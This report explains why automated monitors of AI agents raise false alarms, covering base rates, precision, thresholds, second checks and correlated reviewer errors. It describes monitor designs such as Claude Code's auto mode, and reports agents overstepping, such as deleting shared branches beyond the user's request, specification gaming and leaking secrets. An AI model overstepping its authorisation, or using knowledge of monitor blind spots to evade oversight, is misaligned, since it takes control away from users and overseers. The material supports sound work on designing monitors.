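# How base rates and reviewer disagreement cause false alarms in automated oversight

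## What an oversight system flags and when a flag is false

In automated oversight, a computer program, now usually a large language model, reads what an AI agent, another program or a person does and signals whatever looks wrong. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. The monitor is the program, person or fixed set of rules that reads the record of those actions. A flag is the monitor's signal that a case may involve misbehaviour, and a false alarm is a flag on a case in which nothing was wrong.

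False alarms take up time because someone has to investigate each one before dismissing it. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that repeated false warnings also reduce people's trust in the monitor and make them less willing to act on its next flag. Misses, the cases of misbehaviour that raise no flag, are harmful too, and the designer of a given monitor can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

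### From an action to a flag

A user asked Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, some stored on the user's own machine and others on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's incident log and gives it as one that the company's monitor should now stop.

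In this system, tools that can only read, such as file search, run without any check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor, a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary because a persuasive agent could talk the monitor into approval. It withholds tool output because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. The monitor first answers only yes or no to whether a command should be blocked, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, it reviews the same record again, this time reasoning step by step. If it still flags the command, the system blocks it and gives the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system halts the agent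 and turns to a human.

Other oversight systems let the action go through and send the flag to a person, who later reads the record more closely to decide whether the flag was correct. This second review is called adjudication.

Anthropic's monitor answers yes or no, but many monitors produce a number. For example, the verifiers that *E-valuator* (2025) studies score each action an agent takes. The scores serve as a proxy for the chance that the whole run will end in a correct result, so a low score is suspicious. Someone must set a threshold, the level of suspicion above which the monitor raises a flag. A yes-or-no monitor also has a threshold, but it is implicit. Instructing the monitor to err on the side of blocking lowers the amount of suspicion needed for a yes.

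### Four outcomes and their rates

Every case either involves misbehaviour or does not, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from a worked example in the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to makers of medical tests, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The original example concerns 220 patients and a disease; here, cases replace the patients and misbehaviour replaces the disease.

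| | Misbehaviour | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 44 correct flags (true positives, TP) | 1 false alarm (false positive, FP) | 45 |
| No flag | 7 misses (false negatives, FN) | 168 benign cases let through (true negatives, TN) | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Four rates come out of this table, and no two of them divide by the same number.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
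| Detection rate (recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate) | Share of the cases of misbehaviour that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 44/51 = 86.3% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | Share of the benign cases that the monitor flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 1/169 = 0.6% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of the flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) = 44/45 = 97.8% |
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of all cases that involve misbehaviour | (TP + FN) / all cases = 51/220 = 23.2% |

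Some papers report the complement of the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

The share of benign cases that a monitor flags can be much smaller than the share of its flags that are false, and the two are easily confused. During the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, Welsh police ran face-recognition software over footage of about 170,000 fans. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were false. So 93% of the flags were wrong, although the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the people it scanned.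 The percentages differ so much because few people in a football crowd are on a police list. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on this base rate as well as on the monitor. Calculating the detection rate would also require a count of the listed people the software missed.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic's reported results for its two passes show this trade-off. The first pass alone flags 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the second pass lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%, which is about nine actions, since the test set held only 52 overeager ones.

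A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of case perfectly.

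Neither the ROC curve nor the area under it depends on the base rate, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. It also doesn't determine where to set the threshold, because curves with different shapes can have the same area, as three curves in *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* do. In *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a paper on software that watches computer networks for break-ins, Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003) write that choosing a threshold requires the harm done by a false alarm, the value of a correct detection and the base rate of attacks. When OpenAI deployed a monitor that reviews its programmers' code, it accepted a modestly lower detection rate because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

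### The unit of counting

All of these rates also depend on what counts as one case. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 reached beyond it and went to the monitor, which refused 7, or about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all the agent's actions. The agent found another way after four of the refusals, so the user was interrupted three times. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, since some of the refusals may have been right.

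Longer sessions are more likely to contain a false alarm. If errors fell independently at Anthropic's rate of 0.4% per benign action, a session of *n* benign actions would contain at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which is about 10% for 25 actions and 33% for 100. Errors in real sessions probably cluster, because an agent often repeats similar commands, and clustering would lower the share of sessions affected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software firm Gusto, included a block. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.4%, because it counts sessions rather than actions and includes correct blocks as well as false ones.

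The base rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *E-valuator* counts whole runs, so a false alarm is a flag on a run that ended successfully, however many actions it contained. Network monitoring may have no natural unit. Mell and colleagues show one comparison that counts packets, the small pieces into which networks split data, but they think plotting false alarms per unit of time is probably better.

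### Where the correct answer comes from

Anyone who calls a flag false claims to know the correct answer. The FDA guidance reserves the terms sensitivity and specificity for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. Without such a standard, a manufacturer may report only how often two tests agree. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, and a new test that is better than the old one will agree poorly with it for that reason.

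When testing a monitor, experimenters can sometimes build the correct answer into the test. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, so that approving it would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues use pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, written for the same task. They had to rely on judgement for specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the job, and they kept that label only where two independent experts both gave it. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set were also identified by judgement, since they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

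Human judgement can be a poor standard for deciding whether a flag is false. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 800 of the planted commands that the human tester had approved. If the testers' approvals had been treated as correct, all 800 blocks would have counted as false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues use roughly this standard for everyday traffic. They measure how often their monitor accepts actions that users had approved, so a refusal counts against the monitor even if the user approved the action without reading it. Expert reviewers help only up to a point. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

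The evidence on false alarms is uneven because it is not always known whether a flag was correct. Experiments on AI monitors can use planted or constructed cases, which have known answers but may not resemble ordinary work. Studies of human reviewers measure how much their judgements vary. Records from deployed systems cover real work, but their count of false alarms is only as accurate as the decisions about which flags were false.

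### Misread facts and unclear rules

Sometimes a flag is false because the monitor got the facts wrong. Mell and colleagues mention network monitors that raise an alarm when a common word such as "help" appears in the first 100 bytes of a connection, which also happens in plenty of innocent traffic. A monitor for a coding agent would make a similar error if it classified a branch the agent had just created as a colleague's. Better information or a more capable monitor can prevent such mistakes.

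In other cases the monitor gets the facts right but applies an unclear rule differently from the person who checks it. In the branches example, both can find that the user typed "clean up old branches" and that the agent then tried to delete branches on the server, yet differ on whether those words authorised the deletion. Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and by that strict rule the block is correct. But another user might type the same words and mean the branches on the server. The monitor would have the same record, but to that user the block would be a false alarm.

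The same difficulty also causes misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* quotes Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, who expects the problem to spread as more organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do. He reasons that their monitors will be checking against unwritten standards of good behaviour. Two honest checkers can then disagree about the same flag, and whether the table counts it as correct or as a false alarm depends on which of them decides.

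## Theory: why rare misbehaviour makes most flags false

The detection rate is the chance that a monitor flags a case that involves misbehaviour, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags one that doesn't. Whoever receives a flag needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the chance that a flagged case involves misbehaviour. Bayes's rule gives the precision from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. When misbehaviour is rare, the base rate dominates the result.

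### Precision in counts and as a formula

If 1% of 100,000 cases involve misbehaviour, a monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour and 1% of benign cases will flag 900 of the 1,000 bad cases and 990 of the 99,000 benign ones. A reviewer then receives 1,890 flags, of which 48% are correct. More than half are false, despite the monitor's 1% error rate on benign cases, because there are 99 benign cases for every bad one.

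The formula repeats this count in letters. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *pt* of all cases are bad and flagged, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are benign and flagged, so

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Only the base rate changes in the next table. The monitor and the total of 100,000 cases stay the same.

| Base rate | Cases of misbehaviour | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
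|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because most cases are always benign, while the number of correct flags falls tenfold with each row.

Tests of monitors often hide this effect because their test sets contain far more misbehaviour than a deployment would. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on a set in which 87% of the runs had failed, and at least 97% of its flags were correct. The detector flagged 63% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. They calculated that, at the same rates, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. A detector with a high AUROC can have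 the same problem. One in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) scores 0.879, yet fewer than 8% of its flags are correct when 2% of runs are attacks.

The single number *f* in the formula is an average over many kinds of benign case. It rises with the share of hard negatives, which are benign cases that resemble misbehaviour. Two deployments with the same monitor and the same base rate can therefore have different precision.

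### The odds form and the halfway point

Bayes's rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of misbehaviour after a flag equal the odds before it, multiplied by *t*/*f*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *t* / *f*

For the monitor in the table, the ratio is 90. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of misbehaviour start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. This is the 8% probability in the third row. A flagged case is about 80 times as likely to involve misbehaviour as a case picked at random, so the flag is strong evidence, but the case is still probably benign.

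Half the flags are correct when *pt* = (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the base rate of misbehaviour, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of benign cases flagged. When *p* is small, *f* is approximately *pt* at this point. At a base rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the monitor can flag no more than about one benign case in 1,100 if at least half its flags are to be correct.

Catching more of the bad cases does little to improve precision. If the monitor caught all of them instead of 90%, its precision at that base rate would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise precision to 47%. The false-alarm rate also has more room to improve, since it can, at least on paper, keep falling by factors of ten, while detection stops at 100%.

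How far the false positive rate can fall depends partly on how finely the monitor scores cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that if some share of benign cases receive the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least that share. Suppose a language model rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one benign case in 200. Even if it also gave a 10 to every bad case, at most 17% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

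### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security a generation before it arose with AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computers for break-ins, contrary to what people in the field had thought. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

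The longer version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), sets out the assumptions in full. A small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users produces about 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers try to break in at most twice a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious, a base rate of 0.002%. Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, giving 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

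Suppose the system flags one benign event in 100,000, or about one a day. If it also catches every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms are correct. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are correct. If it instead flags one benign event in 1,000, the officer receives 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so precision is about 2% even though the false positive rate is only 0.1%. Axelsson expects that nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

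Axelsson compared the requirement of one in 100,000 with three published evaluations, using the most favourable figures where an evaluation gave a range. Several systems raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms, including all those that flag whatever is statistically unusual. A few others came close to the requirement, including the best entry in a test run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. He distrusted even that result, because the ordinary traffic in the test resembled the traffic the developers had used to tune their systems. He concluded that nobody had shown whether intrusion detection could work at realistic base rates.

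Axelsson's least secure premise is that security officers stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to cite, only research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He also cites old security lore that a burglar should defeat an alarm during working hours, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

### What carries over to AI agents

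The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, but Axelsson's base rate of 0.002% can't be reused. He called his probabilities subjective, and the base rate for an AI agent depends on the model, the task and what the designer counts as misbehaviour.

Axelsson's forecast also applies poorly to AI agents. He expected the problem to worsen because faster computers would write more log records while the number of attacks would not keep pace. Attackers come from outside, so extra ordinary traffic dilutes their attacks. A misbehaving agent generates the traffic itself, so if it takes twice as many actions, it may well misbehave twice as often, leaving the base rate unchanged. Better training, however, does lower the base rate. If developers halve an agent's rate of misbehaviour, the same monitor raises half as many correct flags and just as many false ones, so its precision falls.

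The choice of unit matters as much for agents as it did for Axelsson, whose event of ten records was a convenience.

Axelsson's assumption that a lone officer handles the alarms is the most outdated. A flag on an AI agent often goes first to a second model, or back to the agent as a refusal, so a false alarm doesn't test a person's patience. In these cases, there is no reason to require that half the flags be correct, and the acceptable precision depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Axelsson's concern about patience still applies when flags reach people.

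### How false alarms accumulate over a session

False alarms add up over a long session, as in the calculation for Claude Code. If each benign action has a 0.5% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, a benign session of 200 actions has a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one false alarm.

Independence is a strong assumption. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold without it. The share of benign sessions with a false alarm is at least the false-alarm rate per action and at most that rate times the number of actions. In this example, the range is 0.5% to 100%. The share would be 0.5% if one session in 200 had a false alarm on every action and the rest had none, and 100% if every session had exactly one. The rate per action alone therefore doesn't determine how many sessions a monitor will interrupt.

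Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each of the second agent's turns before the agent began writing. Its threshold flagged 5% of turns in harmless conversations. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored turns, so if errors were independent, about 69% of them would have contained a flag. Only 59% did, because the flags clustered. A system that halted the agent at the first flag would still have stopped most of the agents that were behaving well.

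A crude way to limit false alarms per session is to divide the allowed rate by the number of actions. To keep false alarms to 5% of 200-action sessions, a rate of 0.025% per action is enough, however the errors cluster. *E-valuator* describes a less conservative method, which records the highest suspicion score in each of a set of successful runs and sets the threshold so that few of those peaks exceed it. Ten high scores in one run therefore count only once.

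*CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, includes a variant that works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and at each step bets that the run is not behaving like a successful one. The bets are set up so that if the run does behave like a successful one, the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake on such a run has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore stays within its 5% false-alarm limit, even if the monitor checks after every step and the run has no fixed length.

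These limits reduce detection. In repeated tests on fresh data, *CURA*'s main alarm caught on average 24% of failing runs when false alarms were limited to 5% of successful runs, 41% when the limit was 10%, and 56% when it was 20%. Raghav found a similar trade-off. The per-turn threshold caught 82% of the turns in which the agent leaked the secret. A threshold strict enough to halt only about one in twenty well-behaved episodes caught 26% of the leaking episodes, and even that figure is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes.

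### When a second check multiplies the evidence

A monitor that takes little compute can read everything and pass its flags to a second check. In the odds form, the second check multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio. At the earlier base rate of 0.1%, the first monitor raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. If all of them go to an independent check with the same error rates, it confirms 81 of the correct flags and about 10 of the false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, while overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020), a paper on medical screening, gives the general formula for precision after *n* independent positive tests as *ptⁿ* / (*ptⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*fⁿ*).

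The second check reviews only what the first monitor flagged, so it can remove flags but can't catch misbehaviour that the first monitor missed. Designers therefore usually want the first monitor to err on the side of flagging.

The calculation depends on the two checks making independent errors, meaning that, among benign cases, the second check is no more likely to err on those the first monitor flagged than on the rest. This assumption fails whenever something about a case misleads both. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test flagged 129 and the second flagged 111. If the errors had been independent, the second test would have flagged about 11 of the 129 again, but it flagged 63.

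Nine of the ten patients with cancer tested positive the first time, and eight of those nine did so again. Requiring two positive results therefore raised precision from 6.5% to 11%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to about 42%. Ten cancers is a small sample, but the 1,299 patients without cancer are enough to show that errors tended to repeat. The second test's likelihood ratio must therefore be calculated only from patients who tested positive the first time. Among them, the second test flagged 8 of 9 with cancer and 63 of 129 without, so it multiplied the odds of cancer by only 1.8.

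*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that the calculation also works in reverse. If a better test can establish the truth, comparing the observed precision with the precision predicted under independence shows how far the checks share their errors.

Two AI monitors can make the same errors because they read the same record, learned from similar data or apply the same unclear rule. Raghav paired the probe with a second detector that read the text of the same conversation, and halted the agent only if both flagged it. With the same limit on halted episodes, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes and the probe alone caught 10.

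However, reviewers that read the same record do not always make the same errors. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's second pass clears about 95% of the first pass's false alarms, presumably because a little reasoning can correct many of the errors in a quick answer.

*Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where one exists. For agents, Raghav suggests using a person, a stronger model or a check on the drafted reply before the agent sends it. When an instruction is unclear, as in the case of the old branches, asking the user for the missing fact helps more than rereading the record, which adds little.

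### When low precision is acceptable

A monitor can be worth running even if its precision is low. A flag is worth raising if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of handling it, so mostly false flags may be acceptable when review is cheap and misses are expensive. At a base rate of 0.01%, the monitor in the table raises 112 flags for every correct one. If a review costs $5, catching each case of misbehaviour costs about $560, which is little to pay to stop an agent from deleting a company's database.

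The same reasoning gives a rule for the threshold. Let *C* be the net cost of flagging a benign case, *B* the net benefit of flagging a bad one, and *q* the probability that the case at hand is bad. Flagging pays when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, when

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The rule applies to each case, not to the average flag. A monitor may have good overall precision because of the clear cases, even though its least suspicious flags do more harm than good. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the slope of the ROC curve, which is the gain in detection rate divided by the rise in false-alarm rate, exceeds (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pB*). With a base rate of 0.1% and a catch worth 1,000 false alarms, this expression is about 1, so the designer should keep lowering the threshold while each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate adds at least one percentage point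 to the detection rate. Gao writes the objective as a benefit times the detection rate, minus a cost times the false-alarm rate, minus the cost of running the monitor. The base rate is implicit in the benefit and the false-alarm cost, which must reflect how often each kind of case occurs.

The objection is sound, but it assumes that the thousandth review costs no more than the first. A monitor that reads a million benign actions a day and flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours. Three reviewers cannot do that much work in a day, so most flags would go unread and any misbehaviour among them would be missed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that in practice review capacity determines the threshold, and cites earlier experiments in which people could examine only 2% of an agent's runs. A designer working to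 such a limit can set the false-alarm rate from benign traffic alone, without knowing the base rate. The cost rule requires the base rate, which is usually the least certain number.

The objection also assumes that someone reviews a flag before the system acts on it. If a flag automatically blocks an action or stops a session, every false alarm does its damage before anyone checks it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. It proposes waiting for a calculated time before acting on a signal. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than rules that act after a fixed number of signals. Waiting suits cases where a suspicious user stays logged in, but it doesn't help against a single command that cannot be undone.

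### Break-even precision

When a flag triggers an automatic response, *C* / (*B* + *C*) is the break-even precision, the share of flags that must be correct for the response to do more good than harm. Two experiments from October 2026 allow us to estimate it, but they suggest different conclusions.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four fairly small open-weight models solve mathematics problems in numbered steps and state their confidence after each step. Theron then overwrote the stated confidence at a chosen step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The 10% figure acts like a flag that gives no reasons. It made a correct final answer more likely when placed at the model's first wrong step, but led models to abandon valid work when placed at a sound step.

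For Llama-3.1-8B, the low figure raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 after a sound one, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50% increased both effects and raised the break-even to 59%. The table gives the results with that instruction for all four models. The last column, calculated from the odds form, shows how common errors must be for a monitor that flags 90% of wrong steps and 1% of sound ones to reach the break-even.

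| Model | Gain after a wrong step (points) | Loss after a sound step (points) | Break-even precision | Base rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% | 4.6% |

The same flag needs four times the precision for Mistral as for Phi-4, so no single standard of precision suits every agent. The Phi-4 figure is the least certain because it comes from only 25 problems, and the loss after sound steps could be due to chance. All four figures also assume that the monitor raises its first flag at exactly the first wrong step, but a real monitor might raise a false alarm earlier. Theron calculates that, with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a model whose first error comes at step six has a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

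In the other experiment, false alarms did almost no harm. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, sends emails and adjusts stock. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run. The experimenters let the agent finish the run five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and compared the success rates. Of 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The five supervisors stepped in on 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, and the average effect on the good runs ranged from zero to a gain of 0.8 points. Mostly the supervisor had replaced the agent's refund or email with a different one, and the agent still completed the task.

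The choice of cases probably explains part of the contrast. Theron used problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so a nudge could easily change the result. Canale and Soulis kept a good run only if the agent succeeded in at least 80% of replays, which selects for runs that are hard to disrupt. Their supervisors also gave the agent a concrete action, while Theron's tag only raised doubt.

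Even if interventions did no direct harm, false alarms would still interrupt good runs. Canale and Soulis subtract 5 points for every interruption, a figure they chose rather than measured. All five supervisors show a clear net benefit with that penalty, and still show a benefit at 20 points, but 71% of the runs in the experiment were failing. If only 1% were failing, GPT-6 Luna, which intervened on all the failing runs and 8 of the 25 good ones, would have a precision of about 3%. Its interventions raised the success of failing runs by 33 points, so with a 5-point penalty it would need a precision of 15% to break even, and at 3% it would do more harm than good. Claude Haiku 5.5 would need about 14% and would have 20%, though that estimate rests on a single false alarm in 25 runs.

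## Theory: how honest disagreement becomes a flag

So far this report has considered a single monitor with a single false-alarm rate. Many oversight systems use several reviewers (people, models or both), and competent reviewers sometimes disagree about a case in which nothing was wrong. Such a benign disagreement can become a flag because one reviewer reads an unclear rule more strictly than the others, because the system passes on any reviewer's flag, or because the system treats the disagreement itself as suspicious. A comparison alarm is a flag on a difference between two reviewers or two outputs.

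### A strict reading of an unclear rule

Suppose coding agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are clear misbehaviour and 95,000 are clearly harmless. The other 4,900 are unclear because honest people read the relevant rule differently. For example, they might disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server. Two reviewers, one strict and one lenient, each flag 90% of the clear misbehaviour and 0.5% of the clearly harmless actions. But the strict reviewer flags 80% of the unclear actions, while the lenient one flags 10%.

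| Reviewer | Flags | Correct flags if the rule allows the unclear actions | Correct flags if the rule forbids them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,485 | 90 (2%) | 4,010 (89%) |
| Lenient | 1,055 | 90 (9%) | 580 (55%) |

The strict reviewer's precision is either 2% or 89%, depending on how the rule is read, even though nobody is mistaken about the facts of the unclear actions. The base rate also changes, from 0.1% to 5%, because the rule determines what counts as misbehaviour. A more capable reviewer would not help, since it would still have to choose a reading. For instance, an AI judge could honestly count an agent's report of a conflict as a fault.

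Programmers diverge in the same way when they work from an unclear specification. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system runs them side by side and compares their outputs or takes a vote. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Every fault found by running the programs against one another came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two programs. In another reactor experiment, the specification at first accounted for 12 of 104 faults. Acceptance testing removed most of the ordinary mistakes but few of the differences in interpretation, so the specification accounted for 10 of the 18 faults that remained.

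### When any reviewer can raise a flag

Some systems flag a case if any one reviewer does, because this rule misses the fewest real problems. But false alarms then accumulate across reviewers, as they do across actions in a long session. If five independent reviewers each have a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probability that at least one of them flags a given benign case is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The system flags almost five times as many benign cases as any one reviewer, even though no reviewer has become less careful.

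A majority rule has the opposite effect. At least three of the five must make the same mistake, which, if each has a false-alarm rate of *f*, happens with probability

10*f*³(1 − *f*)² + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵

or 0.008%, about one benign case in 13,000. If each reviewer detects 90% of misbehaviour, the majority detects 99%. At a base rate of 0.1%, one reviewer's flags are correct 4% of the time, the any-one rule's 1% and the majority's 93%.

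*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that the bounds for actions in a session also hold for reviewers. Without assuming independence, the any-one rule's rate lies between 2% and 10%, and the majority rule's rate lies between zero and 3.3%. The majority vote reaches 3.3%, which is worse than a single reviewer, if exactly three reviewers are wrong whenever any of them is.

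### What shared errors do to a vote

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

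A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so the reliability of a vote depends on how often two reviewers err on the same case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two responses is better. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21.

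*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested two safety classifiers, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign requests. Together they flagged 1.8%, so about 0.2% of benign requests must have set off both. That is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their false alarms were independent, and it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2.

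*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for predicting voting results from such correlations. The formula assumes that the chance of an error varies from case to case, following a beta distribution with parameters *fs* and (1 − *f*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1 and *ρ* is the correlation. In the paper's tests, it predicted the accuracy of juries of identical models to within two percentage points. The table applies it to the five reviewers above, with a base rate of 0.1%.

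| Correlation between errors | False-alarm rate, any one flags | False-alarm rate, majority flags | Precision of majority flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 0.008% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 0.56 | 4.1% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4% |

Even a modest correlation between reviewers removes most of the benefit of voting. At 0.2, the majority raises about 90 times as many false alarms as the independence formula predicts, though still only a third as many as one reviewer. At 0.56, a majority of five reviewers is little better than one. Correlation lowers the false-alarm rate of the any-one rule, but only because the extra reviewers add fewer new flags, which also reduces detection. The 0.56 figure comes from choosing between responses, so we don't know whether frontier models are as correlated when they flag agents' actions.

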